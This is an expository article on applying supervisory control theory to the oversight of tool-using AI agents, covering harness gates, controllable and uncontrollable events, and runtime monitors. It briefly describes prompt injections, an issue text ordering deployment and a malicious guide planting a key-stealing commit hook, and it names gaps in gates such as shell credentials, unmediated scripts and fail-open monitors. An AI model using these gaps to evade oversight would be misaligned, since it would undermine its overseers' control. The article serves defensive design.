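# Controllable and uncontrollable events in overseeing AI agents

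## An AI agent as a sequence of events

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering. It studies systems that move in separate steps, such as a machine starting, finishing a part or breaking down, and an overseer that can block only some of those steps. Given a model of the system and a rule, an engineer can work out whether any such overseer could enforce the rule, and can often compute the one that blocks least. Researchers now apply the theory to AI agents, meaning language models that use tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or deploy software. The theory suits these agents because software between the model and its tools can block a call before it runs, but nothing can block the result of a call that has already run.

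Two control engineers, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham, founded the theory in the 1980s. They outlined it in two pages in *Supervision of Discrete Event Processes* (1982) and gave the full account in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018), Wonham, Cai and Rudie recall that control engineering at the time mostly handled quantities that vary smoothly and obey differential equations. By their account, factories, road traffic, databases and logistics did not fit this approach, so designers relied on simulation and trial and error, often without clearly separating the controller from the system it controlled. They also recall that computer scientists found the theory's mathematics trivial, control engineers found it irrelevant, and one anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control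 engineering". Later applications include the patient support system of an MRI scanner, with more than six billion states, and a canal lock at Tilburg in the Netherlands, though Wonham, Cai and Rudie still considered realistic industrial uses few in 2018.

### One step of an agent

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs, and wraps it in a program, called a harness or scaffold, that acts on what it writes. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model.

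Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The model writes a structured request that names a tool, such as a command shell, and gives its arguments, in this case the command to run. This request is a proposal, and nothing has run yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness reads the proposal and either executes it or refuses it. If it executes the command, it gets back an outcome, such as a listing, an error message or a test report. The harness adds the outcome to the conversation, the model uses it to write its next message, and the loop repeats until the model stops asking for tools.

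Refusals are common in this loop. Anthropic's guide to hooks, small scripts that the coding agent Claude Code runs at fixed points, describes a script that compares the path of every proposed edit with a list of protected files. If the path matches, the script blocks the edit, and the model receives the reason and can try something else. This script is a gate, meaning a check that allows, blocks or replaces a proposal before it takes effect. Failed calls also come back to the model as messages, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to mark them as errors. A refusal and a failure can therefore look much alike to the model, but their effects may differ. A refused call has changed nothing, while a call that ended in a network error may have taken effect before the connection dropped.

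The extent of the gate varies widely between agents. Barbaste and colleagues found a component for safety and permissions in all eleven harnesses. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline of about 100 lines of Python, this component consists of limits on cost and steps. OpenAI's Codex CLI combines written policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and an operating-system-level sandbox. Some calls run outside the developer's harness. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and an application that has enabled them usually receives information about a call only after it is complete.

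### Plants, traces and supervisors

The theory needs little of this detail and treats an agent at work as a series of events. An event is one discrete occurrence, such as a tool call that the harness executes, a result, or a human decision. A finite sequence of events is a trace. The trace can leave out the model's reasoning between calls because that reasoning has external effect only through the calls it leads to (Xiao and Nuzzo, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, 2026).

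The person who builds the model decides what counts as one event. Xiao and Nuzzo give each tool call its own position in the sequence and record the tool's return under the call that produced it. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, treat outcomes as separate events, which suits the theory better because an outcome can break a rule by itself. The model builder also decides how finely to distinguish events. If every email with a different text were a different event, the list of events would be endless, so Gu and Zhu record only each email's class, not its content. As a result, the overseer cannot react to anything the classes leave out.

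The plant, written G, is the model of everything that can happen before any overseer restricts it. The word comes from industrial control, where it meant an actual plant. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, introduce it with a machine that has three states: idle, working and down. Four events move it between them. *Start* takes it from idle to working and *finish* takes it back, *break* takes it from working to down, and *repair* takes it from down to idle. So *start, finish, start, break* is a possible trace, while *start, repair* is not, because there is nothing to repair. In symbols, a plant is

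G = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, Qₘ),

where Q is the set of states, Σ the set of events, q₀ the state at the beginning, and δ the function that gives the next state for each state and each event that can happen there. The set of all possible traces is

L(G) = { s ∈ Σ* : δ(q₀, s) is defined },

with Σ* standing for all finite sequences of events, including the empty one, ε. Every beginning of a possible trace is itself possible, so L(G) contains the beginnings of all its members.

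The remaining item, Qₘ, is the set of acceptable end states, called marked states, in which a task counts as complete. The machine's marked state is idle. A trace that ends in *break* has not reached a marked state, but it can still reach one through *repair*. The theory needs marked states to distinguish a supervisor that keeps order while letting tasks finish from one that keeps order by stopping all work.

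A specification K is the set of allowed traces, a subset of L(G). Because K consists of whole traces rather than single events, it can express rules about the order and number of events. Ramadge and Wonham describe a buffer in which, at every point of every trace, the number of parts taken out is at most the number put in. Gu and Zhu need the same inequality for an agent that deploys software, where the number of deployments so far may never exceed the number of approvals so far. A list of forbidden commands could not express this rule, because after one approval the same deployment command is allowed the first time but not the second.

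For the same reason a supervisor has to take the past into account. Formally it is a map S that assigns to each trace s a set S(s) of permitted events. After *approve*, the set contains *deploy*. After *approve, deploy*, it does not, however the model words its request. The set must always include every event that the supervisor has no power to stop; Σᵤ denotes the set of these uncontrollable events. The traces that remain possible under supervision form the set L(S/G), which builds up one event at a time:

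- ε belongs to L(S/G);
- if s belongs to L(S/G), then s followed by the event σ belongs to it exactly when σ is in S(s) and the longer trace is in L(G).

A supervisor is safe when every event sequence in L(S/G) is also in K. Given a plant and a specification, an engineer can often compute a safe supervisor instead of writing one by hand. A gate computed this way is called a shield.

The second condition contains the basic asymmetry of the theory. An event needs the supervisor's permission and also has to be possible in the plant, but nothing in the definition makes it happen. As Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, put it, the supervisor decides which events are allowed and the plant remains "spontaneous" in choosing among them. Wonham and colleagues explain that this is why the field has the word "supervisor" at all: a controller, in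 the usual sense, forces things to happen, and they wanted a different name for an agent that only disables. (Forcing came in later, as an extension. Tong and Cai's example is an emergency halt that pre-empts whatever else was about to occur.)

Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a puzzle in which a cat and a mouse wander through a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's, but it cannot push either animal through a door. It must keep the two from ever meeting and always leave them a way back to the rooms they started in. The solution is to start with a way out for each, and to shut the mouse in as soon as the cat leaves its starting room. If the mouse leaves first, the cat stays shut in, and the mouse may visit only rooms from which it can get back. Because the supervisor cannot shut that one door, it has to control the doors that lead to it. The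 three-state machine is a more restrictive case, because a supervisor that must prevent every breakdown but cannot disable *break* can only forbid *start*.

### A release agent

Gu and Zhu's main example is an agent that releases software. It plans a patch, then runs the tests and a security scan in either order. The checks pass or fail. If they pass, the agent asks a human reviewer for approval, and the reviewer approves or rejects. An approval lets the agent start one rollout of the new version to production. The deployment infrastructure can then complete the rollout without another call from the agent. An incident may freeze all releases at any moment, including halfway through a rollout, and the freeze stays until something lifts it.

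The rule is that no release may go live during a freeze. A run may end with the release live, or it may end without a release, for instance because a check failed or the reviewer said no. Here is a run that goes well:

*plan, scan, tests, checks pass, request review, approve, start rollout, rollout completes.*

And here is one that breaks the rule:

*plan, scan, tests, checks pass, request review, approve, start rollout, incident, rollout completes.*

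The two traces are identical up to the start of the rollout. After that they differ by one event, which neither the agent nor the harness chose. A supervisor that looks only at whether the agent has completed its checks and received approval would permit the rollout in both cases, and it could not yet tell them apart. Whether it should permit the rollout depends on what it can still block afterwards, which must be computed over all the traces of the plant.

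Gu and Zhu also consider a more familiar danger, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the description of a software issue, telling the agent to deploy immediately, and the model obeys. A rule in the model's prompt, such as "never deploy without approval", offers weak protection because the attacker can write into the same context window.

### Leaving the model out

The plant models the agent by listing what the language model could propose, without predicting what it will propose. Nobody can predict what a large language model will propose after reading an arbitrary web page, so the theory assumes the worst and allows any sequence of proposals, including the one an attacker would pick.

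In Gu and Zhu's design, a component of the harness translates each proposal from text into the plant event it names, or into nothing if it names none. A polite request to start the rollout, an urgent one and an injected one all become the same event, and after the same trace the supervisor gives them the same answer. A refused proposal does not change the trace, although the model may then propose something else. Their safety proof therefore holds for every sequence of proposals and needs no estimate of how likely each one is. The proof covers which actions occur, in what order and how often, but not what the actions contain. If the reviewer has approved a patch with a backdoor, the supervisor treats its rollout like any other.

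Assuming the worst about proposals restricts the agent very little, since the harness can refuse a bad one when it arrives, but assuming the worst about outcomes can restrict the agent a lot. If the plant allows an incident in the middle of a rollout, the supervisor has to act as though one could happen in every rollout, even if incidents are rare. To stay safe, it may have to refuse an earlier step that looks harmless.

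The assumption does not guarantee that the agent will finish its task. A supervisor is nonblocking if every run under it can still reach an acceptable end, but the agent may never take a route that leads there. If the language model never proposes the security scan, the release never happens, and a supervisor that can only forbid events cannot make the model propose one.

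## Which agent actions an overseer can disable

A supervisor acts only by withholding permission for events. An event is controllable if the supervisor can prevent it this way, and uncontrollable if it cannot. Anyone computing a supervisor must first give every event in the plant exactly one of these labels. Each set of permitted events S(s) must contain all the uncontrollable events, Σᵤ, so the supervisor chooses only which controllable events to leave out. With three controllable events, it has 2³ = 8 possible decisions at any moment, however many uncontrollable events there are.

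Eclipse's *Module 3.2*, a lesson for engineers who compute supervisors with software, uses the example of a machine with a button and a motor. Pushing the button is uncontrollable because the operator can do it at any time and the supervisor cannot prevent it. Starting the motor is controllable. With a sensor that detects people, the supervisor could keep the motor from starting while someone is near the machine, even if the operator is pushing the button. The lesson also gives a rule of thumb that when a supervisor sits above other controllers, the commands it sends are generally controllable and the signals it receives are generally uncontrollable. Much the same applies to a harness, which sends tool calls and receives their outcomes. The modeller has to label each event as controllable or uncontrollable, and the software cannot check whether the labels are correct.

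### What the label leaves out

Being able to observe an event is separate from being able to prevent it. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) classifies events as controllable or uncontrollable and, separately, as observable or unobservable, so all four combinations can occur. A harness may detect an incident alarm but be unable to control the incident. Conversely, a sandbox without a network connection stops every outgoing request from the agent's programs, including requests that nobody logs.

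Whether an event is permitted can change along a trace, but whether it is controllable does not. In the release agent, *start rollout* is always controllable, and the supervisor disables it before the approval and may permit it afterwards. *Incident* is uncontrollable, so S(s) must contain it at every point. It is therefore always permitted in the formal sense, even though it is undesirable.

Whether an event is controllable also does not depend on how harmful it is. A production outage, for example, is harmful but uncontrollable. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the word "action" only for events that have external side effects or matter for security, and its monitor checks these before they take effect. This definition covers the events worth checking, which may exclude some controllable ones, such as a directory listing.

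### Blocking and inserting

Researchers who study security monitors made a similar distinction. In an influential early model by Schneider, a monitor watches each action just before it happens and terminates the program if the action would break a rule. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, object that a monitor cannot stop everything it watches, and they separate controllable actions from those that are only observable. A clock tick is their plainest example of an action that is only observable. Another is an administrator giving a user a new role. Most parts of a computer system cannot stop the administrator, but they can take the new role into account when the user makes a request.

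Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, add a second power, that of inserting an action the program never asked for. This gives four kinds of action:

- The monitor can both block and insert it. Their examples are opening a file and sending data over a network.
- The monitor can block it but not insert it, as with sending an email, decrypting a file or receiving input from a user.
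- The monitor can insert it but not block it. An extra delay before a request is one case.
- The monitor can only observe it.

Khoury and Hallé call an action "controllable" only if the monitor can both block and insert it. In supervisory control, an action is controllable if the supervisor can block it. Insertion is closer to forcing, a later extension that Tong and Cai study.

The power to block also has degrees. Khoury and Hallé quote a remark by Ligatti and colleagues that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone out, though it can refuse the email outright. A monitor also cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it does not hold. For example, a harness could add a backup before a risky command, but it could not add a reviewer's approval if approvals require the reviewer's own login. Khoury and Hallé prove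 that giving the monitor more power over any single action never shrinks the set of rules it can enforce. A monitor that can only observe can enforce only rules that no trace could break.

### Sorting an agent's events

Gu and Zhu label the agent's own tool calls, messages and memory writes controllable, because the harness can refuse them. They label tool outcomes, judgments such as whether the checks passed, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents uncontrollable. For the release agent, they also describe an "honest" assignment, in which a rollout's completion is uncontrollable once the rollout has started.

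| Event | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Controllable | The harness holds the proposal and can decline to run it |
| Message the agent sends | Controllable | It leaves only if the harness passes it on |
| Memory write | Controllable | The harness does the saving, and can cap the number of writes |
| Tool result | Uncontrollable | The call has already run |
| Human approval or rejection | Uncontrollable | A person decides, and the harness can only choose whether to ask |
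| Incoming message | Uncontrollable | The sender is outside the system |
| Incident | Uncontrollable | It starts in the world, at any moment |
| Completion of a started job | Uncontrollable | The infrastructure finishes it without another call |

The entry for incoming messages labels them uncontrollable, while Khoury and Hallé count receiving user input among the actions a monitor can block. These labels are compatible because they apply to different events. The recipient cannot stop a stranger from sending an email, but the harness can keep the email out of the model's context. The harness can also hide a tool result, which protects the model from any instructions in it but does not undo the call's effects. A designer who wants to filter incoming text can add a controllable event, *email shown to model*, and leave *email arrives* uncontrollable.

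The supervisor can stop a call from running but cannot stop the model from proposing it, so proposals need the same care. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a program that connects monitors to agents, and considers a rule against unapproved *requests*. The first such request breaks the rule even if the gate blocks it, and the rule's monitor then reports a violation for the rest of the run. If the gate refuses every call while the monitor reports a violation, it also refuses all later legitimate calls. A rule against unapproved *effects* avoids this problem because a blocked request has no effect.

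Ferrando also sorts events by what AgenticRV can hold back while its monitors decide. AgenticRV covers LangGraph (a library for building agent workflows), MCP (a protocol that connects agents to tools) and A2A (a protocol between agents). It can hold wrapped tool calls, outgoing messages and requests to other agents. It can only observe results, errors and status updates, which agrees with Gu and Zhu. It can also observe but not hold a workflow's choice of branch, even though that choice happens inside the developer's own application.

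### Hard cases

A model's reasoning is not part of the trace, so it needs no label. But text that reaches a person or another program is a message, and some gates do not cover messages. The monitor in *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) controls what an agent does to files and over the network, but it lets the agent's reply to the user through. The paper's threat model excludes harm from the text of that reply.

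Scripts are harder to oversee because the harness can only approve or block the launch. Once an agent's script is running in the shell, it may delete files, open connections and start other programs without further approval. For a gate on tool calls, *run script* is therefore controllable, and everything the script does afterwards is uncontrollable. The supervisor has to treat the launch as if any action available to the script could follow.

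Kairos instead puts the gate at the boundary of a small virtual machine in which the agent runs. The agent's changes to the user's working directory and its network traffic have to cross that boundary. They appear there as the same file and network operations whether a tool call, a shell command or a script caused them, so the monitor can refuse each one separately. Hempel and colleagues measured a delay of about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request, which is negligible beside the time a model takes to respond. However, the monitor receives only a changed file or a request to some address, and has to infer what it means without the tool name and arguments that a tool call would include.

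Whether a sub-agent's actions are controllable depends on where it runs. If it works under the same harness, its proposals pass through the same gate, and Gu and Zhu record which agent made each one. If it runs elsewhere with its own credentials, the harness can withhold the task, but once the task is sent, the sub-agent's actions are uncontrollable. Ferrando points out that receiving updates about a remote task gives no control over the remote agent. The harness can send a cancellation request, which AgenticRV can hold back like any other message, but the harness cannot make the remote agent stop. If the sub-agent has no credentials and must go through the harness for each consequential call, those calls become controllable.

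Timing can also make an event uncontrollable for the supervisor. AgenticRV lets some monitors return a verdict while the operation goes ahead, and a verdict that arrives after the release cannot prevent the effect. Similarly, when a reply streams to the user word by word, a check of the complete reply ends after the user has read most of it. Halting an operation midway may still limit the damage, but it does not count as disabling the operation. A developer can also configure AgenticRV to "fail open", so that it permits an operation when a required monitor returns no usable verdict. A call under that setting is controllable only when the monitor works, so it counts as uncontrollable in a worst-case model. Two deployment calls that run in parallel may both pass a check by using the same unused approval, unless the harness checks and releases them one at a time.

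A reviewer who approves everything does not change which events are controllable. Approval is still uncontrollable, because the supervisor cannot prevent it even if it can predict the reviewer's decision. Deployment is still controllable, and the supervisor can still require one approval for each deployment, but the approvals no longer give any information about the patch. Kairos limits what a lax reviewer can do. Its written policy refuses some effects, releases others and refers the rest to a person or a second language model. That reviewer can release only the effects referred to it and cannot overturn a refusal.

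### The same event under different mechanisms

In most of these cases, whether the same action was controllable depended on the gate. Calling an event controllable is therefore incomplete without naming a mechanism that can stop it before it takes effect. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which deals with software that enforces data-protection law, states explicitly that which events an enforcer can suppress depends on what the system does and how it connects to the enforcer.

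*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents BPFence, which turns rules into small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Whether a program can block an operation depends on where it attaches to the kernel. A program at a security hook runs before the operation completes and can deny it, while one at a tracepoint runs after the event and can only raise an alert. One of Galletta's rules kills a process that reads a private login key, connects to the port used for remote logins, and then tries to start another program. BPFence's compiler accepts this rule because *start a program* uses a security hook, and would reject it if the event used a tracepoint. Similarly, AgenticRV either holds an MCP tool call for a decision or only records it, depending on its configuration.

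A designer can therefore change whether an event is controllable by changing the mechanism. Kairos did this for scripts by using a sandbox. Withholding credentials also does this by closing off a way to perform the action. If the agent's shell has a key to the deployment service, a gate on the *deploy* tool covers only one of two ways to deploy, so deployment is uncontrollable. In Gu and Zhu's design, a trusted broker holds the keys, so a direct call from the shell fails. An event that can happen by several routes is controllable only if the supervisor can close all of them. This is why guarantees for running agents assume complete mediation, the condition that no consequential action bypasses the gate.

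Another way is to split an action in two. In the release agent, the start of the rollout is the last step the supervisor can refuse, so Gu and Zhu add a later one it can also refuse. The infrastructure now only stages the new version, and a separate *publish* call puts it live. The supervisor can refuse that call during a freeze. Completing the rollout is still uncontrollable, but it no longer releases the new version.

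Kairos splits file changes in a similar way, by letting the agent write to a private copy that the monitor later applies or discards. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, a malicious guide gets the agent to install a script that runs whenever it commits code. The installation could be legitimate, so the monitor holds the change and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits, the script tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks the request, and the monitor then discards the script. Some actions can't be held this way. For example, if the agent needs the response to a network request before it can continue, the monitor has to decide before the request is sent, without waiting for more evidence. The request is still controllable because the monitor can refuse it.

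### Labelling by wish

Designers are most tempted to label an event controllable when it is one the overseer most wants to prevent. Basin and colleagues discuss a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by watching for failures and refusing logins. Basin and colleagues label failures only observable, because if they were labeled controllable, the monitor could easily satisfy the rule on paper by preventing them. In the running system, failures would still occur, and the monitor might have no plan for what follows.

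Gu and Zhu show the same mistake in the release agent. Their "optimistic labels" let the supervisor disable the completion of a rollout. The computation can then return a supervisor that permits deployments and is safe on the model, but its safety depends on blocking a rollout from completing, which nothing in the real system can do. Some versions of their model also treat the reviewer's decision as controllable, and in several of these the computed supervisor avoids dead ends by forbidding the reviewer to approve.

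Instructing a model in its prompt not to take an action does not make that action controllable, even if the model reliably follows the instruction in tests, because nothing blocks the call if the model fails to follow it.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when reliance on an AI system is justified, defines its policies in terms of the actions a system may take, not the condition of the world. A violation therefore first occurs at an event the system controls, where a safeguard may be able to stop it. For example, a policy of this kind would be "the agent does not publish during a freeze" rather than "production never breaks." Production can still break even if the agent follows every such rule.

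Labeling an event uncontrollable when the gate could block it is a less serious mistake, because the resulting supervisor stays safe, though it may refuse more than it needs to. Gu and Zhu explain that enlarging the set of uncontrollable events removes safe supervisors and adds none. Sometimes no useful supervisor remains, and the designer learns before deployment that a mechanism is missing. Designers should therefore treat a doubtful event as uncontrollable until someone can name the component that would refuse it and show that this component acts before the event takes effect. BPFence's compiler automates part of this check, but it depends on a library that correctly records which kernel hook each event uses.

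## When a rule can be enforced by disabling actions

Once every event is labeled controllable or uncontrollable, a designer can test whether blocking controllable events is enough to enforce a given rule. The designer looks for an uncontrollable event that could break the rule after a trace the rule allows. A supervisor can enforce the rule exactly, permitting every allowed trace and nothing else, if and only if no such event exists. Ramadge and Wonham introduced this test for factories and similar systems, and security researchers later arrived at a closely related test while studying programs.

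### The controllability condition

A run in progress is usually unfinished, so the condition concerns the beginnings of allowed traces. Write K̄ for the set of all beginnings of traces in K, counting each trace as a beginning of itself. If K contained only completed releases, *plan, scan* would not be in K, but it would be in K̄ because an allowed run can start that way. A specification K is controllable if

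K̄Σᵤ ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄.

The set K̄Σᵤ contains every trace made by adding one uncontrollable event to a trace in K̄. Intersecting it with L(G) leaves only the traces that can happen in the plant, and the condition requires all of these to be in K̄. This means that if a run has kept to the rule so far, any uncontrollable event that can happen next leaves it on an allowed path. Checking one event at a time is enough because the longer trace is also in K̄, so the condition applies to it too, and no series of uncontrollable events can lead out of K̄.

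Suppose K is a nonempty subset of L(G) and the supervisor observes every event. Then a supervisor S with L(S/G) = K̄ exists if and only if K is controllable.

To prove that controllability is necessary, assume that such a supervisor exists. Take a trace s in K̄ and an uncontrollable event σ that can follow it, so that sσ is in L(G). Since L(S/G) = K̄, the trace s can occur under supervision. The set S(s) contains σ, because every set of permitted events contains all of Σᵤ. So σ is both permitted and possible after s, which puts sσ in L(S/G) and therefore in K̄, as the controllability condition requires.

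To prove that it is sufficient, assume that K is controllable and build the supervisor. With Σ_c for the set of controllable events, let

S(s) = Σᵤ ∪ { σ ∈ Σ_c : sσ ∈ K̄ }

for each s in K̄. This supervisor disables a controllable event exactly when the event would take the run out of K̄. Its decisions after other traces do not matter, because those traces never occur. The proof that L(S/G) = K̄ goes by induction on the length of traces. The empty trace is in both sets. Now let s be a trace in both sets, and let σ be any event.

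- If sσ occurs under supervision, then it is in L(G) and S permits σ. If σ is controllable, S permits it only because sσ is in K̄. If σ is uncontrollable, the controllability condition puts sσ in K̄.
- If sσ is in K̄, then it is in L(G), and S permits σ whichever label σ has. So sσ occurs under supervision.

Both sets contain every beginning of each of their members, so they contain the same sequences of every length. The proof uses controllability only where σ is uncontrollable, meaning the supervisor cannot disable it.

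Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai (2026), in *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, use this construction for a robot that has to reach a goal without entering a danger zone. A disturbance that the supervisor cannot prevent may push the robot onto another safe route at one place and into the danger zone at another. A specification with three safe-looking routes fails the test because one of them goes through the place where the disturbance can push the robot into the danger zone. Without that route, the specification passes. Whether an uncontrollable event breaks the rule can therefore depend on the trace that precedes it.

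For finite-state models, a program can run the test. FAU's *Controllable Sublanguages*, the documentation for a German university's software library, describes a check that runs the plant and the specification side by side and inspects every combined state. The check returns "false" if the plant can produce an uncontrollable event in a state where the specification does not allow it. The number of combined states is at most the product of the two models' numbers of states.

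The theorem also covers whether a run can always finish. Every trace in K̄ can continue to a trace in K, so if K contains only runs that end acceptably, the supervisor is nonblocking. This assumes that a run counts as finished exactly when it is in K. If a run instead counts as finished whenever it ends in one of the plant's marked states, K must also contain every trace in K̄ that ends in a marked state. FAU gives an example that fails this condition, in which two machines have a buffer between them. After the first machine has put a part into the buffer, both machines are idle and the plant counts as finished, but the rule also requires the buffer to be empty.

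When some events are hidden, controllability is still necessary but no longer sufficient. Tong and Cai state the general result that K must also be observable.

### Two rules for the release agent

Suppose a rule requires that no rollout start without approval, so the number of rollouts started never exceeds the number of approvals. The uncontrollable events that might follow a trace satisfying this rule are the outcomes of checks, the reviewer's decision, an incident, the end of a freeze and the completion of a rollout. None of them starts a rollout, and an approval only increases the number of rollouts allowed. The trace therefore still satisfies the rule after any of these events, so the rule passes. The supervisor from the proof counts unused approvals and disables *start rollout* when the count is zero.

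The rule that no release goes live during a freeze fails when nothing can stop a rollout from completing. One trace is enough to show this:

s = *plan, scan, tests, checks pass, request review, approve, start rollout, incident.*

No release has gone live in s, so s is in K̄. The uncontrollable event *rollout completes* can happen next and puts a release live during a freeze, so the longer trace is not in K̄. FAU's buffer example has the same structure. A machine is already working on a part while the buffer is full, and nothing can stop the machine from finishing.

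Because the rule fails the test, no supervisor can permit all the traces it allows and exclude the rest. A supervisor can still avoid breaking the rule by permitting fewer traces, for example by never permitting a rollout. The designer then has to find the largest part of the rule that a supervisor can enforce.

Both results follow a pattern. If every beginning of an allowed trace is itself allowed, as in these two rules, the specification is controllable exactly when every first violation in the plant happens at a controllable event. The designer can therefore turn a failure into a pass in three ways:

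- A new mechanism can move the violation to a controllable event. With Gu and Zhu's separate *publish* call, the release goes live at an event the supervisor can disable.
- A weaker rule can do the same. "No rollout starts during a freeze" passes, but it lets a rollout that started earlier go live during one.
- A change in the plant can remove the offending trace. If the deployment service itself paused all rollouts during an incident, the original rule would pass, because a rollout could no longer complete during a freeze.

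### Monitors that halt a program

Security researchers studied this question without a plant, meaning a model of the system being controlled. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only terminate the program. Such a monitor evaluates one run at a time, so the policy must be a test that each run passes or fails by itself. The monitor cannot look ahead, so it has to stop a run that currently violates the policy, even if later steps might have repaired the violation. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

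Policies that fit these limits are safety properties, which means that every run that breaks the policy does so at some finite point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. One example is "Send no messages after reading a file". A ban on leaking secrets through a program's output is not a safety property, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output in other runs. "Nobody waits forever for a resource" is not one either, because access could still come after any finite wait.

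Schneider gives a commercial example of the same limit. After a customer has paid, a monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service. It cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller can comply by doing nothing.

Schneider argues that letting the monitor notify the program instead of terminating it would not change which policies are enforceable, as long as termination remains an option. The analysis of halting may therefore also be relevant to a harness that blocks one call and lets the agent continue.

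In supervisory control terms, Schneider's monitor can stop every event, so Σᵤ is empty and every specification is trivially controllable. Schneider noticed an exception, the policy that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since the violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot enforce it because stopping the program does not stop time. If the policy counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program, which also halts the count.

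### Delaying and inserting actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) gave the monitor more ways to respond in *Edit Automata*. They compare monitors that can only halt the program, monitors that can halt it or suppress single actions, monitors that can halt it or insert actions, and edit automata, which can do all three. A monitor must be sound, meaning its output always satisfies the policy, and transparent, meaning it preserves the meaning of runs that were already acceptable.

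The gain from these powers depends on how strictly one reads transparency. If the monitor must pass on each action of an acceptable run before the program takes the next one, and any sequence of actions is possible, all four monitors can enforce only safety properties. This is because a run with an unacceptable beginning may later become acceptable, and a monitor that has already changed the beginning can no longer pass the run on unchanged. But if the monitor may delay actions, an edit automaton can enforce any computable policy on finite runs by withholding actions until the withheld sequence is acceptable, then releasing it. In the paper's example, a customer may take apples only with a matching payment, so the monitor withholds the action of taking them until the payment arrives.

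Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later proved, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), that edit automata can enforce what they call renewal properties on runs that may never end. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when it is acceptable at infinitely many points. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some policies that allow temporary violations, such as a transaction that is invalid until its last step.

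Most of this extra power disappears for an agent. Ligatti and colleagues note that the strict reading is usually right for interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program continues. A tool call is such an action, since the model normally needs its result to choose the next call. Delaying an action is still useful where the harness can supply a realistic result without causing the effect, as with Kairos's private copy of the agent's files.

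### Deadlines and the clock

Basin and colleagues generalized Schneider's exception by dividing actions into controllable and only-observable ones. They also considered only a set U of traces that can happen. Their condition is stronger than the definition of safety. Every violating trace in U must have a finite beginning that does not end in an only-observable action and that no continuation in U can repair. The monitor must therefore be able to stop the action that makes a violation unavoidable.

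They prove that a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is safe in this sense, an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of an acceptable one, and the empty trace is acceptable.

Their deadline example requires a delivery within three time units of every request, unless the system stops in the meantime. Each time unit ends with a *tick* of the clock. Consider the trace

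*request, tick, tick, tick.*

A run with three ticks and no delivery is still acceptable, because a delivery could come before the next tick, so a transparent monitor must not stop the system. If another tick comes first, the deadline has passed. The monitor cannot prevent that tick, and halting the system afterwards is too late. Halting before the fourth tick would avoid the violation, but it would also stop runs that were about to deliver on time. By contrast, the monitor can enforce the ban on logins shortly after a failure by disabling logins, because only a login can break that rule.

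In another of their examples, a system that fails has to undo its earlier actions in reverse order before it does anything else. The monitor can enforce this rule if it can halt the system at a failure. If it can only observe failures, it can't stop a second failure during the undoing from breaking the rule. An agent that has to roll back its own changes can face the same problem when a rollback step fails.

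One step in Basin and colleagues' proof is exactly the controllability condition from supervisory control, K̄Σᵤ ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄, where L(G) is the set of finite traces in U, Σᵤ is the set of only-observable actions, and K̄ is the set of beginnings of acceptable traces in U. Their theory also requires every beginning of an acceptable run to be acceptable itself, because a halt can end a run at any point. A supervisor, by contrast, can distinguish a trace that is allowed so far from a finished one.

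Deciding whether a policy is enforceable can be much harder than running FAU's check. Basin and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for policies written as finite automata that may have several next states for an event, which means that every known algorithm for it can take exponential time. The problem is easy when the automaton has only one next state for each event. No algorithm can solve it for all policies written as automata with an unlimited stack.

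### Irreversible tool calls

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the security tradition to language-model agents. In Ray's model, a call that the gate allows is irreversible, and a blocked call has no external effect. Calls carry data such as recipients and amounts, so there may be infinitely many possible calls. The gate therefore uses a register automaton, a finite-state machine with extra storage for data values and counters, such as the total sent to each recipient today. It can also consult yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an email contains personal data. The theorem assumes that these judgments are always right. Ray separately treats fallible judges and agents that react to refusals.

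By Ray's Theorem 1, such a gate can enforce a nonempty policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and a register automaton with the same abilities as the gate can recognise the traces that have not yet broken it. A gate enforces a policy if it permits no run that breaks the policy and never alters a call in a run that complies.

If the policy is a safety property, the gate can enforce it by running the automaton alongside the agent and blocking any call that would take the automaton into a violating state. Suppose instead that the policy is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite run x such that each finite beginning of x also begins some compliant run. As the agent proposes the calls of x one by one, the gate has to allow each of them, because the agent might be on a compliant run. The gate therefore allows all of x, which the policy forbids. Randomizing the gate's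 decisions or letting it substitute calls does not avoid this.

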